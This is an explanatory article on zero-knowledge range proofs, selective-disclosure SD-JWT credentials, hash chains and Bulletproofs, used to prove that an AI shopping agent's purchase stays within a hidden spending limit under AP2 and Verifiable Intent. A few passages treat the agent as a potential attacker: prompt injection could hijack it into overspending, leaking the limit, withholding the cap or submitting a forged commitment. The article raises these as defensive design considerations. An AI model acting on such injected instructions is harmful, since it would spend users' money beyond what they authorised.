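# Zero-knowledge range proofs and selective-disclosure credentials for proving a purchase is within a spending limit

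## Spending limits for AI agents and the statement to be proved

A zero-knowledge range proof is a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies in a stated interval. A selective-disclosure credential is a signed record whose holder can show some fields to a checker and keep the others hidden. Cryptographers developed both for other uses, such as proving an age without giving a birth date, and shopping by AI agents offers a new one. A person who sends an agent to buy something can sign a spending limit for it. Whoever checks the purchase then needs to know that the price is within the limit, but a seller who learns the limit can charge up to that amount.

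*When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, calls the most a buyer would pay the seller's "central unknown". In its test, the researchers give a buyer's agent a maximum of $200 and tell it to keep the figure confidential. That instruction guards against the agent revealing the limit in what it says. Cryptography protects the limit inside the signed record, which a checker would ordinarily be able to read.

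### One pair of shoes

The running example comes from AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, and Mastercard contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

The sample record in AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets a limit of L = 20000 US cents ($200.00). The user approves the limit and leaves. The signed record is an open mandate, which sets conditions for a purchase that nobody has chosen yet and expires after an hour. In the matching sample in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the agent finds a pair of gold sneakers at a price of p = 19900 cents ($199.00). Once the seller has produced a checkout, the agent uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for exactly 19900 cents.

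A seller who knew L could gain only $1, the difference between L and the price. If the seller had been willing to accept $150 for the shoes, the gain would have been $50.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles: the shopping agent, the credential provider, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and the "trusted surface", the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. The card network has checking duties but is not one of the five roles. The card issuer is not a role either, although a card payment requires one.

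| Participant | Part in the purchase | What it must check | Reason to misuse L |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the limit | That the screen shows the intended conditions | None |
| Agent | Finds the shoes, signs the closed mandate | That shoes, shop and price fit the conditions | None of its own, but an attacker who hijacks it may overspend or leak L |
| Seller | Quotes p | That the checkout is the one it issued, and that shop and items fit the mandate | Strong: it sets the price |
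| Payment processor | Submits the payment | That the payment token belongs to this checkout | Strong if it is the seller, or shares data with the seller |
| Credential provider | Releases the payment token | That the payment meets every condition, including p ≤ L | Weak: it does not set the price |
| Network | Carries the payment | The same conditions, where it takes part | Weak |
| Card issuer | Approves or declines | Funds, fraud signs and its own card rules | Weak |

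In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent first sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and creates a payment token. The agent then sends the seller this token with a separate pair of checkout mandates. AP2's standard conditions for a checkout mandate cover the shop and the items but not the price, so AP2 does not require the seller to compare p with L. Accordingly, AP2 names the credential provider, the networks and the payment processor as recipients of the payment mandate, but not the seller. However, one company may play several roles, and a seller that processes its own payments receives the payment mandate, which contains the limit, and also sets the price.

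Card issuers are in a different position because, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports, merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a way for participants in a card payment to get this information. Those participants include sellers, so it will matter how much the information reveals about L.

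The simplest way to keep L from the seller is to have a trusted party that knows the limit, such as the credential provider, compare the two numbers and answer yes or no, much as a card issuer approves or declines a payment. This needs no special proof. *Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (2026) describes a similar service for compliance rules, which returns a signed statement if a proposed transfer passes and nothing if it fails.

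### The claim

A zero-knowledge proof is for the remaining cases, in which the seller, or someone close to the seller, does the checking. The agent then has to establish this:

> I hold a limit L, signed by a key you trust and given to this agent, and p is at most L.

The price p is public and the limit L is secret. Cryptographers write such claims with the secrets before a colon and the statement about them after it:

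PK{ (L, σ) : Verify(pk_S, (L, USD, pk_A), σ) = 1 and p ≤ L }

Here PK stands for "proof of knowledge", σ is the signature on the mandate, pk_S is the signer's public key, and pk_A is the agent's.

Each part of the statement prevents an attack. Without the signature, the agent could invent a limit of a million dollars and truthfully prove that the purchase is within it. If the checker accepted any key, a thief could sign a mandate for a victim's card. Without the agent's public key, pk_A, anyone who copied the mandate could spend under it, so AP2 requires every open mandate to contain that key. The phrase "a key you trust" is deliberately broad because AP2 accepts mandates from users or from trusted agent providers. The sample mandate for the shoes names a provider's key.

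AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but a snippet on the same page gives it as 100.50. Range proofs work on whole numbers, so everyone has to agree to express amounts in cents first.

Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes that the agent prove nearly the same claim, that it has a mandate signed by the user and that the price does not exceed the mandate's limit. One passage has the proof hide the price too, which is pointless when the seller who quoted the price is also checking the proof. Another example mistakenly has an agent with a $500 limit prove that its credential allows "at least $500", so the seller learns that it can safely charge $500. The threshold in the proof has to be the price, 19900, not the limit. Acharya's security analysis is qualitative, and the paper leaves a prototype to future work and reports no performance measurements.

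Much of the literature treats the reverse case, in which the cap is public and the amount is hidden. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order is under a public cap of $10 million without revealing the amount. Private cryptocurrency payments also hide the amount. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (Morais, Koens and colleagues, 2018) explains that a range proof shows the amount of such a payment is not negative, because a negative payment would take money from the recipient.

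The arithmetic carries over easily, since one agent proves that cap − amount is not negative and the other proves that L − p is not negative, but the basis for trusting the numbers differs. Gopalakrishna stresses that a range proof applies to whatever number the prover committed to and cannot show that this number matches the official record. An order amount comes from the prover's own side, so Gopalakrishna adds further mechanisms to authenticate it. The signature on the mandate can authenticate L, provided that one proof covers both the signature and the comparison. Most of the technical difficulty lies in constructing that joint proof.

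An age check is a closer comparison because it also requires a hidden value to reach a public threshold. Morais and colleagues describe a customer who proves that a hidden age lies between 18 and 200. The law sets the threshold of 18, whereas the seller picks p.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and proofs

A *hash function* turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. If the seller changes the checkout from $199.00 to $199.01, the hash changes completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second checkout with the old hash. AP2 uses this to tie a payment to one checkout. But a hash alone does not hide a price or a limit. A seller who sees the hash of "20000" can hash every amount from one cent upwards and find the match on the 20,000th try, in well under a second. The usual remedy is to mix in a long random value, called a salt, before hashing.

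A *digital signature* uses a private key, which the signer keeps, and a public key, which others use to check the signature. If the user signs a limit of "20000" and the agent changes it to "30000", the signature no longer passes the check, and the agent cannot make a new one without the user's private key. The ordinary check requires the signed data, so a seller who checks a plainly signed limit also sees the limit.

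A *commitment* fixes a number without revealing it, rather like a sealed envelope. It has to be *hiding* (the commitment gives away nothing about the number) and *binding* (the person who made it cannot later open it to a different number). The well-known Pedersen commitment to a number m is

c = g^m · h^r

where r is random and g and h are fixed public values. A toy version keeps only remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. Take a toy limit of m = 5 and r = 4. Then 2^5 leaves 9, 3^4 leaves 12, and 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16, so c = 16. But m = 7 with r = 1 gives 13 × 3 = 39, which also leaves 16. A seller who sees only 16 cannot tell 5 from 7, or from any other number the toy allows, so the commitment is hiding.

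It is not binding, because an agent that finds both openings can switch between them. Finding them is easy here because the numbers are tiny, and anyone can work out that 3 is the remainder of 2^8. Binding depends on the corresponding exponent being infeasible to find, and nobody has published a feasible way to find it on an ordinary computer in groups of practical size.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Gopalakrishna uses Schnorr's protocol as the standard illustration, and it is small enough to work by hand. The prover knows a secret x that satisfies y = g^x, where y is public. In the same toy arithmetic, let x = 3, so y = 8.

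1. The prover picks a random w = 6 and sends a = g^w, which is 18.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge, e = 4.
3. The prover replies with z = w + ex = 18, which counts as 7 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The verifier checks that g^z equals a · y^e. Both sides come to 13.

The definition of a zero-knowledge proof has three parts:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover who knows x passes.
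- *Soundness*: a cheat almost always fails. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same a could calculate x from the two answers, so a cheat can prepare for one challenge at most. That works one time in 11 here, and practically never when the challenge is a number of realistic size.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier could have written the whole exchange alone. Choose e = 4 and z = 7 first, solve for a, and the answer is 18 again. The verifier can produce this record without x, so the record cannot teach the verifier anything about x.

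For the shoes, completeness means that an agent with L = 20000 can always prove its claim at a price of 19900. Soundness means that it has no realistic chance of doing so at 20100. Zero knowledge means that the seller learns that L is at least 19900 and nothing else about L. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the agent doesn't need to wait for a challenge from the seller. It computes the challenge itself by hashing the statement and its own first message, then sends the complete proof in a single message.

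The remaining terms describe people and firms. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), the standard for the SD-JWT credentials that AP2 uses, distinguishes an issuer who creates a credential, a holder who keeps and presents it, and a verifier who checks it. Calling the issuer a "signer" avoids confusion when a card issuer is also involved. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, from W3C, the web's main standards body, lists students among its holders and employers among its verifiers. For example, a university signs a degree certificate, the graduate keeps it and an employer checks it.

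In the shoe purchase, the signer is the user or the agent's provider, the holder is the agent, and the verifier is whoever checks the limit. This arrangement is slightly odd because the agent holds a secret that belongs to the user, whereas a graduate who hides a poor mark is protecting their own.

### Hiding, comparing and unlinking

Discussions of private credentials often run three goals together, and a tool can meet one and miss the others.

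The first is to hide a field. Fett and colleagues explain that the holder of an SD-JWT sends the verifier only the fields it chooses to reveal. The agent could show the permitted shop and withhold the limit L. The seller would then learn nothing about L, but could not check the price against it.

Proving a comparison about the hidden field L is a separate task that requires a predicate proof, which lets the seller verify that L ≥ 19900 without learning L.

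Unlinkability means that nobody can recognise two presentations as coming from the same holder. Suppose the signer signs a commitment to L and the agent shows that same signed commitment in two shops. Each shop gets a sound proof without seeing L, but both now hold the same string, so they can combine their quotes if they compare records.

Existing designs can meet some of these goals without meeting the others. *json-proof-algorithms* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, includes a single-use scheme that offers selective disclosure with ordinary signatures, but presentations of the same credential can be linked. To avoid this, the holder has to collect fresh credentials, one at a time or in batches. An absent user would have to approve several mandates before leaving, and each spare mandate could be used to spend another $200. W3C describes BBS signatures, a newer kind,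 as directly providing both selective disclosure and unlinkable proofs, but neither property proves that a price is within a limit.

Unlinkability adds little when the agent buys one pair of shoes from one seller, because the seller needs a delivery address anyway. It becomes useful when the agent uses the same mandate with several sellers, because each proof reveals another price within the limit.

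## SD-JWT mandates and what they reveal about the limit

AP2 stores its mandates as selective-disclosure JSON Web Tokens (SD-JWTs), which are signed pieces of structured text. The format requires only a hash function and an ordinary digital signature, but a verifier must still read the spending limit to compare it with a price.

### Salts, digests and disclosures

Suppose that a mandate has only two fields, a permitted shop and a limit of 20000 cents. An SD-JWT for it works as follows:

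1. The signer picks a random salt for each field and puts the salt, the field's name and its value together in a short list, such as [salt, "limit", 20000]. The standard calls this list a disclosure.
2. The signer hashes each disclosure. The result is a digest.
3. The signer puts both digests into the token and signs it. Neither the shop nor the limit appears in the signed text.
4. The agent receives the token and both disclosures.
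5. To show only the shop, the agent sends the token and the shop's disclosure. The verifier hashes the disclosure, finds the same digest in the token and checks the signer's signature.
6. The agent adds a key-binding signature, using the private key that matches the public key in the mandate. It covers the name of the intended verifier, a number that is used only once, the time and a hash of everything the agent is presenting.

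The last step stops a seller from copying a presentation and using it somewhere else. In AP2's sample, the key-binding part has the credential provider set as its audience. It also contains the closed mandate, so the agent's one signature ties the presentation to that verifier and authorises the payment of 19900 cents.

Without the salt, a seller could guess the limit by hashing likely amounts. A round limit would be even quicker to guess, because a seller counting up in steps of $10 would reach $200 on the twentieth attempt. The sample payment mandate has a 16-byte salt, which allows about 3 × 10^38 values. To test the single guess "$200", the seller would have to hash it with every possible salt, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion hashes a second. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires salts that are random enough to prevent guessing.

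Each field also needs its own salt. If the signer used one salt for both fields, the agent would reveal it when disclosing the shop, and the seller could go back to guessing the limit.

Even with good salts, the number of digests is visible. A mandate with twelve permitted shops may have twelve digests, even if the agent reveals only one shop. AP2 therefore lets the trusted surface add decoy digests that correspond to no field.

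Salts don't prevent tracking, because every presentation of a given SD-JWT contains the same signature and digests. AP2 allows the agent to take the same open mandate to another seller once it has a receipt for a rejected order, and the two sellers can then link their records. Fresh copies of the mandate would prevent this only if each had new salts and a new agent key, but they would also bring back the risk that the agent spends every copy.

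### Inside the open payment mandate

The signed part of AP2's sample open payment mandate contains a single digest, beginning "3YRtZ". The disclosure behind it holds nearly the whole mandate: its type, the conditions, the agent's public key, and the times of signing and expiry. One of the conditions has the type "amount_range":

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| currency | USD |
| max | 20000 |
| min | 0 |

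The other two conditions list the permitted shops and tie the payment to the matching checkout mandate. AP2 also has a condition for a budget over several purchases, which the sample does not use.

Only the shop has its own disclosure, nested inside the large one. AP2 makes the entries in its lists of shops and payment instruments selectively disclosable, but not the maximum. The large disclosure contains both the limit L and the agent's public key. A verifier of the payment mandate needs that key to check the agent's signature on the closed mandate, and it cannot get the key without also getting L.

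Moving the maximum into a separate disclosure would not solve the problem. For this condition, AP2 requires the payment amount to lie between min and max, in the same currency. For the sneakers, the verifier checks that 0 ≤ 19900 ≤ 20000. It cannot do this with only a digest of the maximum, because hashes do not preserve numerical order.

Making the cap a separate disclosure could be dangerous, because an agent that hides it may appear to have no cap. Hiding an entry in a list of permitted shops doesn't harm the user, since it only leaves the agent with fewer places to shop. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent would withhold the cap. The verifier must therefore require either the cap or a proof about it, and AP2's format provides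 only the cap.

### How the maximum can reach the seller

AP2 keeps the price cap out of the seller's checkout mandate, but the seller may receive the payment mandate and forward it to the payment processor.

In AP2's example of a purchase made while the user is absent, the agent sends the seller a payment token that includes the payment mandates, which the processor later verifies. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for shopping between agents and sellers, similarly puts the payment mandate inside a composite token that the seller forwards to its processor.

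Anyone who holds the open mandate and its disclosures can read the limit. The sample encodes each disclosure in base64url, a way of writing data as letters and digits that anyone can decode without a key. A wallet could encrypt the token for the processor so that the seller could pass it on but not read it. However, UCP's extension specifies where the mandate goes and does not require that encryption.

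A credential provider could also leave the open mandate out of the token. AP2 requires the processor to check that the token belongs to this checkout and suggests including the closed payment mandate for this check. The closed mandate contains the price of 19900 but not the limit, which the credential provider has already checked.

However, another passage in AP2's documentation requires the processor to verify the user's signature on the payment mandate. When the user is absent, the agent signs the closed mandate, so the user's signature is only on the open one. The processor could check that signature without seeing the disclosure that contains L, but it would not know which agent key the user had approved. It therefore needs that disclosure to verify the whole chain from user to agent to payment.

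The separation between seller and limit disappears when the seller is also the credential provider. AP2 allows this, and gives a seller's store of payment instruments as an example. Many shops have such a store because they keep their customers' cards on file. Like a seller that processes its own payments, such a shop can read L and also sets the price. An SD-JWT cannot stop the shop's pricing software from using the value of L that its payment software has read.

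The user has some protection because the seller signs a checkout at $199 before the agent creates the closed payment mandate. A seller that finds L in the token learns it too late to raise that quote unnoticed, but it can still reject the order and offer a new price. A seller that had quoted $150 would see that it could charge $50 more, and might claim that the price of the shoes had just gone up. It could also save the limit for the customer's next visit.

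Parties can also combine their records after the sale. The payment mandate and the checkout mandate contain the same hash of the checkout, so that an investigator can match them in a dispute. AP2 leaves other sharing to agreements between the parties. A seller that gets the payment mandates for its past orders from a processor can look up the limit behind each order.

### The intent mandate of version 0.1

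In AP2's first version, which Google announced in September 2025, the seller was meant to receive the user's instructions in a record called an intent mandate. AP2's *Life of a Transaction* explains that the seller needed this record to decide whether it could fulfil the request. Version 0.1 planned support for purchases made while the user is absent for a later release, but already described how they would work.

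In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible and has $1,000 to spend. The user signs these instructions as an intent mandate, which the seller receives. The seller can then either ask the user to choose among several kinds of seat or supply the cheapest tickets that qualify, and it makes that decision knowing that the user would pay $1,000.

Another passage treated this knowledge as a benefit. A user wants a green jacket that is out of stock, and tells the agent to offer up to 20% more for it. The agent puts the offer into a signed intent mandate. The seller's agent recognises what AP2 calls "high-value intent", and may find a returned jacket or place a special order before quoting a higher price. The user may well be happy with this, since the jacket was otherwise unavailable. But a seller with ten green jackets in the warehouse would learn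 from the same message that it could charge 20% extra for one of them.

The intent mandate's message format had no field for a maximum price. It had a description in ordinary language, such as a request for cool red shoes in the user's size, and optional lists of sellers and products. A limit could therefore reach the seller only in the description, where software could not reliably enforce it.

The sample code's developers saw the problem. *An Illustrated Guide to AP2 (Agent Payment Protocol)* (Chiao, 2025) reproduces the instructions for its shopping agent, which must leave the user's price guidance out of the intent mandate, warn the user that the seller will see the rest, and use the price only to filter the seller's results. In the demonstration, the seller receives a request for an "espresso coffee maker" and returns machines at $89.99, $249.00 and $599.99.

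A mandate without a price works when the user is there to approve the final price. If the user has left, no one else has a signed limit to check the purchase against. AP2 also planned to use intent mandates as evidence in disputes over agents that exceeded a user's budget, which requires the signed record to include the budget. Under version 0.1, an absent user therefore had to either show the seller the limit or go without a signed one. Version 0.2 uses two separate mandates, so users no longer face that choice with sellers that do not handle their own payments.

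### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard released its related framework, Verifiable Intent, as a draft in March 2026. It also uses SD-JWTs, but it builds a chain of three layers in which each layer contains the public key that verifies the next. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes them as follows for a purchase by an absent user:

| Layer | Signer | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
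| Card credential | Credential provider | Email address, last four digits of the card, card scheme, public key of the user's device | About a year |
| User's instructions | User's device | Checkout conditions, payment conditions, agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent's final record | Agent | One part with the payment, another with the checkout | About five minutes |

The agent splits its final record between two recipients. The card network gets the payment values and the payment instrument, and the seller gets the checkout. As in AP2, both parts contain the same hash of the checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.

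The user's instructions are split in the same way. The checkout mandate holds the conditions on shops and items, and the payment mandate holds the range of permitted amounts, including the limit L. The user's device puts the agent's public key in both, so a seller can verify the agent's signature with the checkout mandate alone. The seller can read the permitted shops and items that the agent discloses, but not the amount range. The network reads the limit because it has to enforce that range.

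Nishant Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes these as "tailored views" for different parties. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* announcement, the parties need to share only the minimum necessary information about a transaction. With an SD-JWT, whoever checks the amount must see L itself. Mastercard lists "no novel cryptography" among the design principles, and the framework has no way to prove a comparison.

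The division also depends on how the records travel, which Mastercard leaves out of scope. The network's part could therefore pass through the seller's systems, as AP2's token does. The text describing an item could also reveal the limit. One of Mastercard's examples is a request for a racket and some balls under $300. If an agent copied the whole phrase into a product description, the seller would learn the limit from the checkout mandate.

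Verifiable Intent also makes a shopper easier to recognise than AP2's one-hour sample does. The user's instructions can last 30 days. To check the device's signature on them, a seller needs the device's public key from the card credential, which lasts about a year. Even if the agent hides the email address every time, sellers that check the full chain and compare their records can recognise the same device throughout that year.

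### A ladder of signed thresholds

An SD-JWT can support a comparison if the signer makes the comparison in advance. For example, mobile driving licences can carry a signed field stating that the holder is over 18.

For a spending limit, the signer could include a series of true-or-false statements in steps of $50, starting with "at least $50" and "at least $100". With L = $200, the first four are true and the rest are false. To buy the sneakers at $199, the agent discloses that "at least $200" is true. The seller learns that it could have charged $1 more, but can't tell whether the limit is $200 or $2,000.

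At other prices the ladder reveals more. For shoes at $151, the agent has to disclose the same statement, and the seller learns that the agent could have spent at least $49 more. A range proof would have shown only that L is at least $151. In general, a ladder can reveal almost one full step of spending room beyond the price.

Limits that fall between two steps cause a different problem. If L is $220, a $210 purchase is within the limit, but the agent can't prove it because "at least $200" is too low and "at least $250" is false. The agent has to give up the purchase or go back to the user.

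The signer includes the false statements so that the number of digests doesn't reveal the limit. If the signer included only the true ones, a seller could count four digests and conclude that L was at least $200 and below $250. Every ladder therefore needs the same number of steps, up to some standard maximum. The salts are essential here too, because without them a seller could find out in two guesses whether a hidden statement was true.

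Smaller steps reduce the rounding but make the mandate larger. Each digest adds about 61 bytes to the final token, so a ladder with one-cent steps up to $10,000 would have a million digests and take about 60 megabytes. A better choice is to make each step 1% higher than the one before. Going from $1 to $10,000 then takes about 930 digests, or less than 60 kilobytes, and the rounding on a $199 pair of shoes is at most about $2.

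### Hash chains

A hash chain proves the comparison to the exact cent. Write H^n(s) for the result of hashing a value s n times in a row. The signer picks a random secret seed s, hashes it L times, and puts the result into the mandate where the verifier can see it:

c = H^L(s)

The agent receives s and L. To prove that a price p is within the limit, it hashes the seed L − p times and sends the result:

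v = H^(L−p)(s)

The verifier hashes v another p times and checks that the result is c. For example, with a limit of 5 and a price of 3, the agent hashes the seed s twice and the verifier hashes the result three more times. For a price of 6, the agent would need a value that hashes to s, and finding one would require running the hash function backwards, which is infeasible.

The seller does not learn L, because v looks like a random string whether it is the seed itself or the result of a million hashes.

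For the sneakers, the agent hashes 100 times and the verifier 19,900 times. At five million hashes a second, a realistic speed for one processor core, the verifier needs about four milliseconds. But the verifier's work grows in proportion to the price and to the number of units in a dollar. USDC, a stablecoin, counts in millionths of a dollar, so the same $199 would take 199 million hashes and about 40 seconds.

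*HashWires* (Chalkias et al., 2021) removes most of this work by giving each digit its own short chain. The simplest version fails for the sneakers, where the limit is 20000 and the price is 19900. The limit is larger, but the agent cannot show that the limit's second digit, 0, is at least the price's second digit, 9.

The signer solves this by also committing to 19999, which is within the limit too. Each of its digits is at least as large as the corresponding digit of any price up to $199.99, so the original 20000 is needed only for a price of exactly $200.00. Other five-digit limits need up to five such numbers. The signer has to pad shorter lists and shuffle every list, because a list's length and order would otherwise reveal information about L.

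To prove p = 19900, the agent uses the chains for 19999. It hashes nine times for each of the last two digits, where it has to get from 9 down to 0. The verifier hashes once for the first digit and nine times for each of the next two:

| Work for L = 20000 and p = 19900 | Single chain | One chain per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | 20,000 hashes | 39 hashes |
| Agent | 100 hashes | 18 hashes |
| Verifier | 19,900 hashes | 19 hashes |

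These counts exclude the padding and the few hashes that link the separate chains. The verifier's work falls by a factor of about a thousand. For the price in USDC, that work is still 19 hashes because the additional digits are all zeros. Chalkias and colleagues report proofs as small as 305 bytes for numbers of up to 64 bits.

Hash-chain range proofs are not zero-knowledge, because the seller receives a value v that it could not have produced alone. The seller can show v to anyone else as evidence that the mandate allows at least $199, or hash v once to get a valid proof for $198.99. So v cannot serve as permission to pay, and the agent still has to sign the exact price with its own key. Sellers can also recognise the mandate by the commitment c, which stays the same in every presentation.

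Both kinds of chain rely on an honest signer to create the seed. In AP2, the agent assembles the contents of a mandate, and the trusted surface shows them to the user and signs them. If a hijacked agent could supply c, it could hash a seed a million times and submit the result while the screen showed a limit of $200. The user could not tell, because c looks random either way, and the agent could later prove it was allowed to spend $10,000. The trusted surface must therefore choose the seed and calculate c itself, using the limit it shows the user.

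## Range proofs on a hidden limit

A hash chain proves that a limit covers a price, but its commitment does not support arithmetic. With a Pedersen commitment, a seller can subtract its price from a limit it cannot see. The agent then only has to prove that the result is not negative.

### Subtracting the price

Most implementations use elliptic curves, whose points combine by addition instead of multiplication. The commitment g^m · h^r becomes

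C = L·G + r·H

where G and H are fixed public points, r is a random number that the agent keeps secret, and L·G means G added to itself L times. The numbers L and r count modulo a large prime q, which is about 7 × 10^75 for a widely used curve.

The seller has C from the agent and knows its own price p, so it can calculate

D = C − p·G = (L − p)·G + r·H

D is a commitment to L − p with the same random number r. For the sneakers, D = C − 19900·G, which hides the value 100. The seller cannot read this value, and the agent cannot substitute a different D because the seller calculates D independently.

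The same holds in the toy arithmetic with remainders after division by 23, where a limit of 5 with r = 4 gave the commitment 16. For a price of 3, the seller divides 16 by 2^3 = 8 and gets 2. Committing directly to the difference, 2, with the same r gives 2^2 × 3^4 ≡ 4 × 12 = 48, which also leaves a remainder of 2.

No amount of computing power can extract L from C alone, because for every possible limit, some r gives the same C. As in the toy version, binding depends on the agent not knowing the number k for which H = k·G. Morais and colleagues therefore derive H by hashing a public string to a point on the curve. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but it doesn't reveal k.

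### Why the difference needs a range proof

D is a valid commitment whatever the price. Exponents in the toy version repeat every 11 steps, so if the seller charges 7 against a limit of 5, the difference of −2 counts as 9. The agent can truthfully claim to know the number inside D, even though the purchase is over the limit. On a real curve, a difference of −100 counts as q − 100, a 76-digit number.

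To rule this out, the agent proves that L − p is between 0 and 2^n − 1. With n = 32, the largest permitted difference is 4,294,967,295 cents, or about $42.9 million. The range includes 100 but not q − 100, which is far larger.

The range has to be much smaller than q. In the toy version, n = 3 would permit differences from 0 to 7. An agent with a limit of 1 could then accept a price of 7, because the difference of −6 counts as 5 modulo q. With 32-bit prices and a 76-digit q, no negative difference can fall inside the range.

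A purchase at a public price p needs only one range proof. The proof shows that the hidden limit L equals p + d for some non-negative d. The seller can see that p is an ordinary positive price, so L must be at least p. The signer also has to keep L below 2^32. Otherwise d could be too large for the range when the price is low, and an honest agent could not prove that the purchase is within the limit.

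A hidden amount needs two range proofs. In Gopalakrishna's trading system, the cap is public and the order is secret, so the verifier calculates cap·G − C instead. An order of $7.35 million under the $10 million cap leaves 265,000,000 cents, which is in range. But an order of minus $5 would leave 1,000,000,500 cents, which is also in range. The trading agent therefore also has to prove that the order is in [0, 2^32).

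The same applies if both numbers are secret, as they would be if an agent paid with a cryptocurrency that hides amounts. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction. The prover has commitments to two times at which software recorded a piece of writing's progress, and wants to show that enough time passed between them. Subtracting one commitment from the other gives a commitment to the gap, whose random number is the difference between the random numbers in the original two. The prover knows both, so it can make a range proof about the gap. An agent could subtract a hidden price from a hidden limit in the same way, and also prove that the price is not negative.

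### A proof for each bit

The oldest approach is to write the difference in binary and prove that every digit is a 0 or a 1. In binary, 100 is 1100100, because 64 + 32 + 4 = 100. The agent makes a separate commitment to each bit:

| Weight | Bit | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | C₆ = G + r₆·H |
| 32 | 1 | C₅ = G + r₅·H |
| 16 | 0 | C₄ = r₄·H |
| 8 | 0 | C₃ = r₃·H |
| 4 | 1 | C₂ = G + r₂·H |
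| 2 | 0 | C₁ = r₁·H |
| 1 | 0 | C₀ = r₀·H |

A 32-bit proof has 25 more commitments, all to 0. The agent picks every random number freely except r₀, which it calculates so that r₀ + 2r₁ + 4r₂ + … + 64r₆ equals r, the random number in D.

The seller multiplies each commitment by its weight and adds the results. The bits contribute 100·G and the random numbers contribute r·H, so the total is D. This ties the bits to the signed limit without further proof.

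The agent must also prove that each commitment contains 0 or 1, without revealing which. Otherwise, an agent that is $1 short could put −100 in the lowest position and 0 everywhere else, and the weighted sum would still match D.

C₂ equals r₂·H if it contains 0, and C₂ − G equals r₂·H if it contains 1. So the agent has to show that it knows a number that, multiplied by H, gives either C₂ or C₂ − G. Schnorr's protocol proves this for a single point, and anyone can fake a record of the protocol by choosing the challenge first. An *OR-proof* combines a real Schnorr proof with a faked one. The two challenges have to add up to a number the agent doesn't control, so it can fake only one of the proofs.

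If the agent commits to the bit 1 with the random number 2 in the toy arithmetic, the commitment is 2 × 3^2 = 18. Dividing by 2, the factor that encodes the bit, leaves 9.

1. For the false claim that the bit is 0, the agent chooses a challenge of 3 and a reply of 6. It works backwards to the first message that fits them, which is 3.
2. For the true claim that the bit is 1, the agent chooses a random 4 and calculates an honest first message, 3^4, which leaves 12.
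3. The agent sends both first messages, and the seller sends back an overall challenge of 10. The false claim has already used 3, so the true claim must use 7.
4. The agent calculates the honest reply: 4 + 7 × 2 = 18, which counts as 7.
5. The seller checks that 3 + 7 = 10. For the claim that the bit is 0, it checks that 3^6 equals 3 × 18^3, and both leave 16. For the claim that the bit is 1, it checks that 3^7 equals 12 × 9^7, and both leave 2.

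Both claims pass the same kind of check, so the seller cannot tell which one the agent faked. With the Fiat–Shamir method, one hash can replace the seller's challenges for all the bits. As a test, Gopalakrishna put a 2 where a bit should be and made 2,000 random attempts to forge the OR-proof. All failed, although the method's security rests on its mathematical proof, not on this test.

For each bit, the agent sends a commitment, one of the two challenges and both replies. The seller can work out the other challenge by subtraction and recover the first messages from the equations in step 5. Each of the four values sent takes about 32 bytes, or 128 bytes per bit. A proof for 32 bits therefore takes 4,096 bytes plus 32 for the overall challenge, or 4,128 bytes in total.

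Real versions vary around this figure. Gopalakrishna's takes 28.3 kilobytes, but it is designed to be easy to audit and teach from. According to *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017), early designs for private Bitcoin payments needed about 5 kilobytes to cover two 32-bit amounts. In all of these versions, doubling the number of bits in an amount doubles the size of the proof.

### Bulletproofs

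Bulletproofs, the range proof by Bünz and colleagues, takes only 608 bytes for a 32-bit number. It treats the bits as a single list and proves one equation about the whole list.

With n = 8 and the lowest bit first, the list for 100 is

a = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)

and the weights are

w = (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128)

Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products gives their *inner product*, which is 4 + 32 + 64 = 100. To show that the entries of a are really bits, the agent makes another list by subtracting 1 from each entry:

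b = (−1, −1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0, −1)

In every position, a or b is 0, so their product is 0. This is true only if every entry of a is 0 or 1. If an entry of a were 2, the entry of b below it would be 1 and their product would be 2.

The proof then has four stages:

1. The agent commits to both lists in a single curve point, using a different public point for each entry. It also commits to two lists of random numbers, which it will use as masks.
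2. Random challenges combine all the conditions on a and b into one equation, which says that the inner product of two new lists has a certain value. If any condition were false, the combined equation would almost certainly be false too. For example, when a challenge merges 32 conditions into one, the probability that it conceals an error is less than one in 10^74.
3. The new lists would reveal the bits, so the agent masks them. It commits to two numbers that describe how the masks will affect the inner product, receives another challenge, and adds the random lists multiplied by that challenge. The seller can then use D to check the masked inner product.
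4. Sending the masked lists would take 2n numbers. The agent instead shrinks them by repeated halving.

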